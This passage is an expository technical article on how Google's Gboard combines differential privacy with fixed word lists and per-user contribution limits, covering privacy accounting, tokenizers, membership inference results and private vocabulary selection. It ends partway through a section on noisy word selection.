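# Fixed vocabularies and per-user contribution limits alongside differential privacy in production model training

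## Differential privacy and the two measures added to it

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, suggests the next word as a person types. The suggestions come from a small language model, a program that assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The model works best when trained on what people really type, which includes chats, text messages, search queries and sometimes passwords. Neural networks of this kind can memorise unique strings from their training text. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) notes that a rare phrase can identify the person who wrote it and tie that person to a secret. Google installs the finished model on millions of phones. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) argues that nobody can realistically control access to the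 model or its predictions, so the protection has to lie in the model itself.

Differential privacy (DP) is the standard mathematical way to limit how much a training procedure's result can depend on any one person's data. Companies that train on users' text often add two simpler measures, fixing the model's vocabulary before training starts and limiting how much each user contributes. Gboard is the best-documented case of using all three together.

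### What the guarantee promises

DP is a property of a training procedure, not of any particular model that comes out of it. The procedure has to involve randomness, and the definition compares its behaviour on two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains some unit of data and the other lacks it. A procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

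Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. This bound holds whatever else an attacker knows and whatever method they use.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a certain person's messages were in the training data, and then studies the model. Ignoring δ, a guarantee of ε = 1 means the attacker can end up at most 73% sure that they were. At ε = 10 the limit rises to 99.995%. Yet Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that the working convention in machine learning is to call ε = 1 "strong" and ε = 10 "reasonable". The argument for accepting ε = 10 is that the bound covers the worst possible dataset and the best possible attacker, and that real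 attacks fall short of it, as auditing research cited by Xu and Zhang suggests. This argument is fair, but it relies on empirical evidence, because the theorem alone guarantees little at ε = 10.

δ is roughly the probability that someone's privacy loss exceeds ε. It must be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of users, because a procedure that published all of one random user's messages would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. Google uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for Gboard.

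### What counts as one unit

The definition does not specify what D contains that D′ lacks. This difference is the privacy unit, and a value of ε means little until the unit is known. The first practical methods for training neural networks with DP used a single training example as the unit. This is a weak choice for typed text because every word a person types can serve as a training example. One user may supply thousands of examples, and the same address or phone number may appear in dozens of them. Even if DP guarantees that the model barely depends on any one of those examples, the model can still depend heavily on all of them together.

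Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) for one user weakens to (16, 0.53) for a group of sixteen users. The same arithmetic applies to one user with sixteen examples under a per-example guarantee, and a δ of 0.53 is no protection. McMahan and colleagues considered deriving per-user guarantees from per-example ones in this way but rejected the approach as impractical. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) adds that one person's examples tend to resemble each other, so removing one leaves much of the same information in the rest.

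User-level DP avoids both difficulties by treating everything one user contributed as a single unit. This comes closest to what people usually take DP to mean. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the core promise as a result that stays roughly the same whether or not any one person's data was included. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) also mentions intermediate units for text, with sentences, paragraphs and documents as candidates.

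Strictly speaking, Gboard's privacy unit is the device. For someone with one phone, this is equivalent to protecting the person. If someone types on a phone and a tablet and both take part in training, the guarantee for that person is weaker than the reported figure, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*.

### One round of training

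Google trained Gboard's models with federated learning, in which devices compute updates to a model on their own data and send only the updates to a server. In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, McMahan and Thakurta (2022) distinguish data minimisation from anonymisation. Federated learning provides data minimisation, which means that the company collects as little data as it can. On its own, it does not ensure anonymisation, which means that the finished model retains nothing peculiar to one person, because a model can memorise a phone number from an update just as it can from a stored message.

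McMahan and colleagues introduced DP federated averaging (DP-FedAvg), the algorithm that joins the two. One round of the version Google deployed in 2020 works as follows.

1. *Local training.* The server selects n devices and sends each one the current model. Each device trains the model on its own text by ordinary gradient descent, then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The difference, Δ, is its update.
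2. *Clipping.* An update is a long list of numbers, one per parameter, and it has a length ‖Δ‖ in the usual geometric sense. If that length exceeds a bound C, the device scales the update down to length C. As a formula, Δ becomes Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖).
3. *Averaging.* The server adds up the clipped updates and divides by n.
4. *Noise.* To every parameter in the average, the server adds a random number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.
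5. *Update.* The server adds the noisy average to the model, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

Clipping is needed to determine how much noise is enough. It ensures that a phone can move the average by at most C/n, however many messages it holds and however unusual they are. Noise of about that size then blurs the difference between a round with that phone and a round without it.

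The 2020 settings were n = 20,000, C = 0.8 and σ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. One user could therefore shift the average by at most 0.8/20,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the noise had a standard deviation 0.8 times as large. That ratio is the noise multiplier. (One can equally compute it on the sum of the updates, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.64, and divide by C. That it comes out at the same number as C is a coincidence.)

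Both C and n involve a trade-off. A low C distorts the updates, while a high C requires more noise. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried a range of bounds on public posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and got the best results with one that clipped the updates from about 90% of devices in each round. The choice of bound had little effect on accuracy. Between C = 0.1 and C = 2.0, the share of words the model predicted correctly stayed between 23.4% and 24.2%.

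Raising n shrinks the noise needed on the average in proportion to 1/n, so a company with enough users can add privacy with little loss of accuracy by doing more computation. McMahan and colleagues studied this with Reddit posts from 763,430 users. Without differential privacy, and with 100 users a round, their model predicted 17.5% of words correctly. They estimated that a model with 5,000 users a round would match it at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, for roughly sixty times the computation. They did not train that larger version, but based the estimate on training with 100 users a round at the noise level that 5,000 would permit, after checking with a 1,250-user run that round size made almost no difference to accuracy.

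### Keeping the account

Training takes thousands of rounds, and each round that a user joins reveals a little more about that user. Privacy accounting computes a single ε and δ for the whole run from the noise multiplier, the number of rounds and the contribution limits. Adding up the ε of every round is valid but badly overstates the privacy loss, and the sharper theorems for combining (ε, δ) pairs are awkward to use.

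Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a more convenient unit of account, zero-concentrated DP or zCDP, which measures the loss by one number, ρ. The formal condition uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures (indexed by α) of how far apart two probability distributions lie. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α above 1, the divergence between its outputs on D and on D′ is at most ρα. For practical purposes the following rules matter more than the definition:

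- A step that adds Gaussian noise with noise multiplier z costs ρ = 1/(2z²).
- The costs of successive steps add up.
- A total of ρ implies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ one chooses.
- If a procedure has cost ρ for one unit, it has cost k²ρ for k units together. A user with a thousand examples, under a per-example guarantee, multiplies ρ by a million.
- Further processing of the result, such as compressing the model to fit on a phone, costs nothing so long as it doesn't go back to the private data.

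With the 2020 setting of z = 0.8, each round that a device joins adds ρ ≈ 0.78 to its privacy loss. Two thousand rounds of 20,000 devices require 40 million participations, and Google's best estimate of the population was four million devices, so the average device would have joined about ten times. Its total privacy loss would be ρ ≈ 7.8, or ε ≈ 35 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is worthless as a formal guarantee.

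There are two ways to lower the provable privacy loss of such a system. The first, which the theory behind DP-FedAvg relies on, is for the server to pick devices at random and keep its picks secret. An attacker then can't tell which rounds a given device joined, and the provable loss falls a good deal. The second is to strictly limit how often a device may join and to add more noise. Google's first production model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish one that McMahan and Thakurta announced in 2022, used the second method and reached ρ = 0.81. That is ε ≈ 9.4 by the conversion rule above, and a tighter numerical calculation gives the 8.9 that Xu and Zhang report. For comparison, the US Census Bureau chose ρ = 2.63 for the 2020 census.

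### The 2020 deployment and its two additions

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a next-word model on phones whose owners typed in Spanish. The model had 1.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and training took about three weeks. They chose the settings on the Stack Overflow posts because tuning on private data also weakens privacy. In a live test, the model's first suggestion was right 11.03% of the time, compared with 10.24% for the older statistical model.

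The DP mechanism was designed for a trusted server and an attacker who holds the finished model. It therefore did not protect against someone inside Google who could read the updates as they arrived. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) explain in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that protecting the released model took priority because far more people can access it than can access anything inside the training system, where access controls and code review apply.

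That assumption no longer holds. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe Gboard's new system, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, and only inside trusted execution environments, which are processors that shield a computation from the machine's operator. Outsiders can check the program that adds the noise. Because the phones no longer compute updates, Google now defines federated learning by users' control over their data rather than by where the computation happens. An English model trained with this system had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, and users typed as fast with it. The hardware has known weaknesses, so the system still requires some trust.

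Ramaswamy and colleagues mention the two additions in a single sentence of their 2020 paper. They describe their tests as part of a "multi-faceted approach" to private training, and name a fixed vocabulary and a limit on each user's training data as other parts. Neither measure was new, since the Reddit experiments of 2017 had also used a list of 10,000 words and cut every user's text to 1,600 words.

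A fixed vocabulary is a list of words settled before training. Any word not on the list, such as an unusual surname, is replaced with the same placeholder, so the model never sees the original. Contribution limits take two forms. An example cap, k, is the largest number of training examples that the pipeline keeps from one user. A participation limit restricts how many rounds a user or device can join and how close together those rounds can be. The 2020 sentence concerns the example cap, while the formal guarantees from 2022 onwards rely on participation limits.

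In the 2020 deployment, Google applied the clipping and noise in full, but Ramaswamy and colleagues declined to claim a specific ε because the server could not verify that it drew devices uniformly from a population of known size. Instead, they inserted artificial phrases into the training data and measured whether the model memorised them. Xu and Zhang later placed this deployment in the lowest of three tiers, for models whose guarantee is finite but too weak to count as reasonable.

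### Three roles for a protective measure

No ε is on record, but the 2020 paper lists four protections: noise, clipping, a fixed word list and a cap on each user's contributions. Because these measures do different jobs, judging a pipeline requires knowing what each one does, not just how many there are.

The privacy proof requires some measures. One is clipping, because no amount of Gaussian noise yields a finite ε unless each user's influence is bounded. In Gboard, the proof also came to require participation limits in 2022, when they became an input to the calculation of ρ. If a pipeline applies such a measure carelessly, for example by letting some devices ignore their waiting period, the published privacy figure is wrong for those devices.

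Other measures, such as pretraining on public text, improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that a Gboard model pretrained on public web pages reached a given accuracy about 1,000 rounds sooner at the same noise level. The privacy proof also holds without pretraining, but the company must then either run the extra rounds, which increases ρ, or stop early and ship a worse model.

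Some measures give protection that is not included in the differential privacy proof. A fixed vocabulary is one of them, provided that the list comes from somewhere other than the users' own messages. Vocabulary size does not enter the calculation of ε, so a model with 10,000 words and a model with 30,000 have the same ε if they use the same noise, rounds and limits. Yet a word-level model cannot produce a surname that isn't on its list, regardless of the attacker's skill or the amount of noise. The fixed vocabulary does not protect a secret made up of common words.

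One can find a measure's role by removing it from the design and redoing the privacy accounting. If ε is no longer finite, the proof required the measure. If the guarantee still holds but requires more noise or reduces accuracy, the measure was improving the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. If neither the guarantee nor the trade-off changes, but an attack that used to fail now works, the measure was providing protection that the accounting did not include. A measure can have more than one of these roles.

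The answer also depends on the pipeline, as the example cap shows most clearly. In Gboard's federated training, the clipping bound applies to a device's whole update, so the proof doesn't need a cap. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for a device with an arbitrarily large amount of text on it. When training runs in a data centre with an algorithm that clips each example separately, a user's influence grows with the number of examples they supplied. A user-level guarantee then requires a cap, which is the k in k²ρ.

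## What a fixed word list keeps out of the model

Fixing the vocabulary is the simplest of Gboard's protective measures and the easiest to overestimate. In a word-level model, which treats each whole word as one unit, it takes four steps.

1. *Settle the list.* The company chooses, say, 10,000 words before training starts and leaves them alone afterwards. The origin of the list matters, because a list compiled from users' messages can itself reveal what they typed.
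2. *Map the text.* A program splits each message into words and looks each one up. It replaces every word that isn't on the list with the same placeholder.
3. *Train.* The model treats the placeholder as one more word. It learns where unlisted words tend to occur, which helps it predict the words around them.
4. *Bar the placeholder from the suggestions.* When the finished model ranks candidates for the next word, the keyboard skips the placeholder and shows the best real words.

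Suppose someone types *Mrs Szymborowicz says the alarm password is kestrel74vq, don't tell Dan*. Only the surname and the password are missing from the word list. With □ as the placeholder, and without capitals and punctuation, the training text becomes *mrs □ says the alarm password is □ don't tell dan*. The two most sensitive words are gone, but the text still shows that someone told someone an alarm password and wanted to keep it from Dan.

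### Why training cannot undo the mapping

The last layer of a word-level model computes one score for each entry on the list and turns the scores into probabilities. Let h be the vector of numbers in which the network summarises the preceding words, and let each listed word w have its own vector v_w. Leaving out a small constant per word, the probability of w is

P(w | preceding words) = exp(v_w · h) / Σ_u exp(v_u · h),

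where the sum runs over all the words u on the list. A program then looks up the spelling of the winning entry. Since *kestrel74vq* has no entry, no setting of the parameters can give it a probability above zero. This holds even if everything else goes wrong, for example if a bug disables the clipping or one phone joins every round.

The mapping also prevents the parameters from encoding the password's letters in a form the model can't output. If the password had been *heron51xz*, the mapped message would have been the same, and so would every update computed from it. Each possible final model is therefore equally likely with either password. If the list doesn't depend on the users' text, and the DP unit is the choice between one unlisted word and another in the same position, then ε and δ are both zero, which noise can't achieve. This guarantee is very narrow. It hides which unlisted word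 the person typed, but not the fact that there was one, or any of the words around it.

### What gets through

A fixed word list does not keep out secrets made entirely of listed words. A list of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ five-word phrases, so a random one is about as hard to guess as a random string of eleven letters and digits. If the alarm password had been *lemon orbit carpet thursday violin*, the mapping would have left it intact, and a model without other protection could have memorised it. Ramaswamy and colleagues built each artificial phrase for their memorisation test from five words on the model's list, so their test covers this kind of secret.

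Most sensitive information is written in ordinary words. A reasonable word list would include every word in *Dan's biopsy came back positive*. The placeholder replaces a rare surname like *Szymborowicz*, but a common first name like *Dan* stays in the training text, next to whatever the message says about that person.

Whether a fixed word list keeps out numbers and addresses depends on how the program splits text. If it treats a ten-digit phone number as one word, that word is almost certainly not on the list and is dropped. If it splits numbers into digits, and the ten digits are on the list, the whole phone number passes through as ten ordinary entries. An e-mail address can also pass through if the program splits it at the punctuation and the first name and surname are both on the list. Judging a pipeline therefore requires the splitting rules as well as the list.

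The list also doesn't protect listed words while an update is on its way to the server. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the training of Gboard's next-word model, assuming an attacker who can read individual updates. They recovered the words a user had typed with high accuracy, along with their order, and noise added on the device did not stop them. The 2020 DP mechanism, which assumed a trusted server, was not meant to prevent such an attack. One remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates. Xu and colleagues used it for two of their more than twenty Gboard models.

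### Tokenizers that can spell anything

All of this assumes a model whose units are whole words, but most current language models use different units. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this is because new words appear constantly, so any list of whole words leaves some text that the model can't process. Most developers see this gap as a defect, but it protected the person with the alarm password.

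The usual way to close the gap is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. These values stay in the vocabulary, so every string can be encoded. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), most current open models use either byte-level BPE or a tokenizer that falls back on bytes when no other token fits. *Say Anything but This* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 among the byte-level models. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) notes that the method has largely eliminated out-of-vocabulary words from large models.

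A tokenizer of this kind might split *kestrel74vq* into *k*, *est*, *rel*, *7*, *4*, *v* and *q*, or at worst into eleven single bytes. Either way, the whole password goes into the training text, and the model can produce it piece by piece.

Models get plenty of training on the single bytes that spell a typical password, so a lack of training can't be counted on to make them handle those bytes badly. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds that the 128 single-byte tokens for basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation make up 13–36% of all tokens. Bytes that encode other characters are rarely used. They account for about 0.2% of the tokens in one recent model, Qwen3.8, and come mostly from rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables missing from the vocabulary, emoji and scripts the vocabulary doesn't cover.

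These vocabularies are also fixed in advance, so a company that trains with one can truthfully say that it uses a fixed vocabulary. But a fixed vocabulary can block secrets only if its units can't be combined to spell words that aren't on the list. In most current language models they can be combined this way, so the vocabulary blocks no secrets. A small vocabulary can have the same problem as a large one. Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000, while the Luganda model described in *Pearl-Chat* (2026) has only 8,192, fewer than the 10,000 words on Gboard's list, and its tokenizer can still encode any string.

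A fixed word list can also be applied after training. In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, Chen, Suresh and colleagues (2019) trained neural models for Google's keyboard on pieces of words, with inventories of 4,000 to 30,000 pieces that covered every letter and digit. They then converted the result into a word-level model for the phones, because word-level models run faster there. The converted model can produce only words from a hand-curated list, so it could not reveal the password *kestrel74vq*, but the neural model on the server would have been trained on the password in pieces. Applying the list after training therefore protects against people who hold the converted model, but protecting against someone who obtains the original requires doing the mapping before training.

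### Whether a shorter list hides who took part

A fixed word list is a poor defence against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn only whether a certain person's text was in the training data.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, tested a setup close to Gboard's. They trained a small next-word model on the Reddit comments of 300 people, with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most frequent words and a placeholder for everything else. They then recorded how highly the model ranked the words each person had written, and trained a classifier to tell participants from outsiders by those ranks. The classifier made no mistakes when it had access to the model's ranking of the whole vocabulary.

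Song and Shmatikov could often identify a participant from a single query by choosing sentences with the rarer words on the list. The model ranked these words much higher in sentences from its training data than in new ones. For the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary, which made up 87% of the text, it behaved the same on training text and new text.

They varied how much of the ranking the attacker could see, but not the length of the list. They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random participant above a random outsider, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.998 with the top 500 words visible, 0.788 with the top 100, and 0.572 with the top five. A keyboard that shows three suggestions therefore reveals little through the screen. But Gboard's model is stored on the phone, where a determined attacker may be able to read every score.

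Training on more people helps more. The attack's AUC was around 0.9 with 4,000 people in the training data and lower with 10,000, and Gboard trains on millions. Song and Shmatikov expected their method to fail once the training data covers tens or hundreds of thousands of people, though they thought an attacker who can inspect the parameters might still succeed against models trained on tens of thousands. They also attacked a model they had trained on 5,000 users with user-level DP, at ε = 4.1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ (a weak δ for so few users), and did no better than guessing. Some of that may be due to the larger group, but the attack still worked well at 4,000 users without DP, so the noise and clipping probably explain most of the drop. The private model was also less accurate and hardly ever predicted a rare word.

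If the rarer words on the list expose people, a shorter list should help protect them. The most direct evidence comes from topic models, a simpler kind of model that sorts documents by theme. A topic model describes each topic by a probability for every word in the vocabulary and ignores word order. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling*, Manzonelli, Zhang and Vadhan (2024) trained 128 extra models on random halves of a collection and compared how well a document fitted the models trained with it and those trained without it. They counted how many training documents the attack could identify while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand documents from outside the training set.

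| Collection | Vocabulary | Documents | Average words per document | Training documents identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about news events | 5,942 | 5,698 | 9 | 12.8% |
| Machine-learning papers (NIPS) | 10,346 | 1,494 | 893 | 44.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 74,781 | 18,037 | 84 | 21.1% |

Across the three collections, attack success does not follow vocabulary size. The newsgroup posts have by far the largest vocabulary, but the attack did better on the research papers, a small set of long documents. Increasing the number of topics from 5 to 25 raised the success rate on the research papers from 31.8% to 72.5%, with the vocabulary unchanged.

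Manzonelli and colleagues then shortened the vocabulary of the tweets. They chose words with a differentially private procedure, which roughly keeps a word if enough documents contain it after noise is added to the count, and deleted all other words before fitting the topics. The selection has its own privacy loss, ε₁, which adds to the loss from fitting the model, ε₂. Lowering ε₁ shortened the list, and it weakened the attack about as much as lowering ε₂ did. They explain that an unusual document affects the model through rare words, which the selection removes. The topics stayed about as coherent when ε₁ was 3 or more, so they advise allocating most of the privacy budget to the model and less to the list.

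This result fits what Song and Shmatikov found about rare words. It does not show that a shorter list is safer in itself, because lowering ε₁ changes both the length of the list and the noise in its selection. The result also comes from a topic model, which is very different from a neural network that learns word order.

Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, trained the same networks on the same text with BPE vocabularies, which are made of pieces of words, of different sizes. In one test they trained on question-and-answer pairs, with vocabularies from 1,280 to 20,776 units, and checked how often the model could reproduce the answer when given the question. Larger vocabularies led to more memorisation, even when the number of parameters stayed about the same, and also made membership inference easier.

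Kharitonov and colleagues think larger BPE vocabularies increase memorisation because they encode the same sentence in fewer units, and shorter sequences may be easier to memorise. To check, they enlarged a vocabulary without shortening the text, by randomly replacing each unit with one of two synonyms, and memorisation initially fell. The proposed mechanism doesn't apply to a word list, because a message of eleven words has eleven units whether the list holds 10,000 words or 30,000. For a BPE tokenizer, the experiment is a reason to consider a smaller vocabulary, but it provides little evidence about the sizes now in use, which are many times larger than any tested.

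### A smaller model and less noise

The list also helps with accuracy. Most of the parameters in a word-level model belong to the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues gave each word in Gboard's models two vectors of 96 numbers, one for representing the word as input and one for scoring it as a suggestion. Ten thousand words therefore take up 1.9 million parameters, compared with about half a million for the rest of the network. The models with 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words have 2.4, 4.4 and 6.4 million parameters in total.

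The server draws a random number with standard deviation σ for each of the model's d parameters. The squares of these numbers add up to about dσ², so the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. Clipping limits each device's update to length C, however large the model is. With the same clipping bound and noise multiplier, the noise vector is therefore √(4.4/2.4) ≈ 1.35 times as long in the 20,000-word model as in the 10,000-word model, and √(6.4/2.4) ≈ 1.63 times as long in the 30,000-word model.

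The British English model trained with at least 6,500 devices a round and a noise multiplier of 7. With 2.4 million parameters, a single draw of noise has length 7C × √2,400,000, or about 10,800C. The 6,500 updates, each clipped to length C, add up to at most 6,500C, even if they all point the same way. With 6.4 million parameters, the noise grows to about 17,700C. Training still works because the noise points in random directions and largely cancels over thousands of rounds, while the useful part of the updates accumulates.

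The factor of 1.6 probably overstates the damage, though. Each parameter receives noise with the same σ in all three models, so the vectors for *the* and *password* are no noisier in the largest one. The additional noise is in the vectors for the added words, which are the rarest on the list. Those vectors receive noise in every round but useful information only when somebody types the words. Common words can still be affected, because bad scores for thousands of rare words can displace a good suggestion.

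*Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Apple that kept a vocabulary of 100,000 words but had the server pick a random sample of them in each round. Devices trained the full model and sent back the word vectors for the sampled words only, scaled up to compensate for the rounds in which a word was left out. The server added noise only to what it received. The experiment used posts from Stack Overflow and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Without privacy, perplexity was 51.0. At ε = 2, it was 66.5 with noise on the full model and 64.8 with samples of 5,000 words.

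Sampling cut the size of the updates sevenfold, which shortens the noise vector by a factor of about √7 ≈ 2.6, but it recovered less than 2 of the 15 points lost to privacy. Sampling also adds some randomness, so the comparison isn't exact. On voice assistant queries, where training began from an existing model, the full 100,000-word model scored 67.2 with noise everywhere and between 67.0 and 67.1 with sampling. This evidence suggests that less noise is a real but modest advantage of a short list. A company with enough devices can also offset a noise vector 1.6 times as long by using 1.6 times as many devices in each round.

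### Words the keyboard can never suggest

Despite these benefits, a fixed list leaves out many words that people type. Chen and colleagues report that the American English model on Google's keyboard had an out-of-vocabulary rate of 18.08% in live use. Such keyboard models use lists of up to 200,000 words, and a list of 10,000 can hardly do better. Google has put a good deal of work into finding the missing words. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes a separate model trained on phones to learn them, and warns that such a model may memorise what it shouldn't. Google later developed a method with privacy protection for the same purpose, described in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024).

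A fixed word list serves some users worse than others. In languages such as Russian, a single root takes many forms that each need their own entry, so a list of a given length covers less of what people type than it would in English. The placeholder especially protects people with unusual names because it keeps those names out of the model, but the model then can't predict them.

The words a fixed list excludes are also easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues tracked training by "in-vocab" accuracy, which, as the name indicates, measures accuracy on words in the list. This is a sensible way to compare training runs with the same vocabulary but a bad way to choose the vocabulary's length, because failing to suggest a word outside the list doesn't count as a mistake.

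The right length for the list depends on what the model is for. Gboard's next-word models use 10,000 to 20,000 words. If the right word is missing, the person only has to type it, which takes a moment. Google uses about 30,000 words for the models that re-rank candidates while a person is still typing, where the keyboard has to infer the intended word from imprecise taps or swipes. A missing word is a bigger problem there because the keyboard may put a different one in its place.

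Some of the loss can be recovered without changing the shared model. The older Gboard model that Ramaswamy and colleagues used as their baseline included a small component built from the user's typing history. If such a component stays on the phone, it can suggest *Szymborowicz* to the one person who types it every day without adding the name to anyone else's keyboard.

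## Building the word list without revealing users' words

A fixed word list keeps *kestrel74vq* out of the model only if the password isn't on the list. The keyboard needs the list to spell its suggestions, so every phone that has the model also has the list, and anyone who unpacks the files can read it. If a company compiles the list from users' messages and includes a word only because one person typed it, the company has published that person's word. Noise added during training can't undo this, because the leak happens before training starts.

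The vocabularies of OpenAI's large models have a separate entry for *davidjl*, a string from one Reddit user's data, as Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*.

### Why a minimum number of users is not enough

The obvious precaution is to list a word only if at least 50 users typed it. This keeps out an unguessable password, because nobody else types it. It still isn't differentially private. Suppose exactly 50 people typed *szymborowicz*. The word is then certain to be on the list, and if one of the 50 leaves the dataset, it is certain to be off it. Taking S as the set of lists that contain the word, the definition of DP requires

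1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which no ε can satisfy unless δ = 1.

An attacker can use this cliff to find out whether a particular person types a rare word. The attacker sets up 49 accounts and types the word on each. If nobody else uses it, the next edition of the list contains the word only if the target typed it too. Raising the threshold to 500 makes the attack more laborious but doesn't remove the cliff.

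A private rule has to replace the cliff with a slope. Let p_n be the probability that a word with n users gets onto the list, and suppose for now that each user submits only one word. A word that nobody typed can't be listed, so p_0 = 0. DP then requires

p_n ≤ e^ε · p_{n−1} + δ

for every n, along with a matching condition on the probability of leaving the word out. A word that only one person typed can therefore be listed with probability δ at most, and each further user can multiply the chance by roughly e^ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a word with ten users has at most one chance in 780,000. The probability can pass one half at 23 users and 99% at 27.

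### Taking the list from public text

Taking words from a public source avoids revealing users' words, because the source doesn't depend on what they type. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google refined its Spanish word list with the Real Academia Española, which looks after the Spanish language. The missing words included common names, brands and places, technical words such as *euribor* and *tensiómetro*, and verb forms particular to Spain, such as *cuidáis*. After Google added them and retrained its models, the share of typed words that weren't on the list fell by 7.3%. People also typed faster and changed fewer words after entering them.

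Dictionaries are slower to add new words like *Wordle*, and they leave out common spellings like *cooool*. Written sources such as Wikipedia also differ from chat in other ways. Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*, measured the effect of this mismatch. They trained small language models on Reddit and Stack Overflow posts, simulating federated learning with DP at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They tested both word lists and BPE tokenizers, with 10,000-entry vocabularies built either from Wikipedia or, in violation of privacy, from the users' own posts.

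| Training posts | Source of vocabulary | Unlisted words (word list) | Words predicted correctly (word list) | Words predicted correctly (BPE) | Perplexity (BPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Wikipedia | 13.0% | 17.7% | 22.2% | 276.5 |
| Reddit | Users' posts | 5.5% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 256.9 |
| Stack Overflow | Wikipedia | 9.8% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 124.6 |
| Stack Overflow | Users' posts | 2.0% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 108.2 |

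The mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy for a model that uses a word list. On Reddit, the model with the Wikipedia list lost more than a quarter of its correct predictions. The loss is much smaller with BPE, which can still represent a missing word by using more pieces. The paper's abstract reports a 20% rise in perplexity, but the table shows rises of 8% on Reddit and 15% on Stack Overflow. The largest rise in any of the reported comparisons is 17%, for a vocabulary of 5,000 on Stack Overflow.

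Choosing public text that looks more like users' text does not reliably produce a better vocabulary. Stack Overflow posts are closer to Reddit posts in word frequencies than Wikipedia is. But a Reddit model had a perplexity of 283.6 with a BPE vocabulary built from Stack Overflow, worse than the 276.5 with one built from Wikipedia.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a remedy that takes the vocabulary from the private model itself:

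1. Train a language model with DP, using a BPE tokenizer from public text.
2. Generate a large amount of text from this model.
3. Train a new tokenizer on the generated text.
4. Give each new token a starting vector, the average of the vectors for the old tokens that used to spell it.
5. Continue the DP training with the new tokenizer.

The generated text doesn't make much sense, but its word frequencies are close to those of the real posts, which is enough for building a tokenizer. Steps 2 to 4 don't go back to the users' data, so they add nothing to the privacy loss. To test the new vocabulary, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the first model on half of the data and a fresh model on the other half. Perplexity was 257.7 on Reddit and 108.7 on Stack Overflow, within 1% of the perplexity with a tokenizer built from users' posts. They also tried switching tokenizers during a 5,000-round run.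 Switching after 1,000 rounds was too early because the model had not yet learned enough about users' words, and switching after 4,000 was too late for the model to adjust.

The remedy requires a first model that can spell any string, so only clipping and noise protect against that model outputting a user's password. A company could also compile an ordinary word list from the generated text, but the list would have the same privacy guarantee as the model. That guarantee may be acceptable at ε = 2, but much less so at ε = 10.

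### Selecting users' words with noise

The alternative is to build the list directly from users' words with a differentially private procedure. Researchers call this task private partition selection or differentially private set union. The basic method dates from 2009, when its inventors used it to release search queries.

1. *Limit.* Each user submits at most m different words.
2. *Count.* The server counts how many users submitted each word.
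3. *Noise.* The server adds a random number to each count.
4. *Threshold.* The server lists the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T, and throws away the rest along with their counts.

The simplest version draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If its scale is b, the noise exceeds a positive number x with probability ½e^(−x/b). The proof requires separate cases for words that only one person submitted and words that other people also submitted.

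For words that other users share, removing one user lowers at most m counts by 1 each, a total change of at most m. Adding Laplace noise of scale b = m/ε to each count ensures that this removal changes the probability of any set of noisy counts by at most a factor of e^ε.

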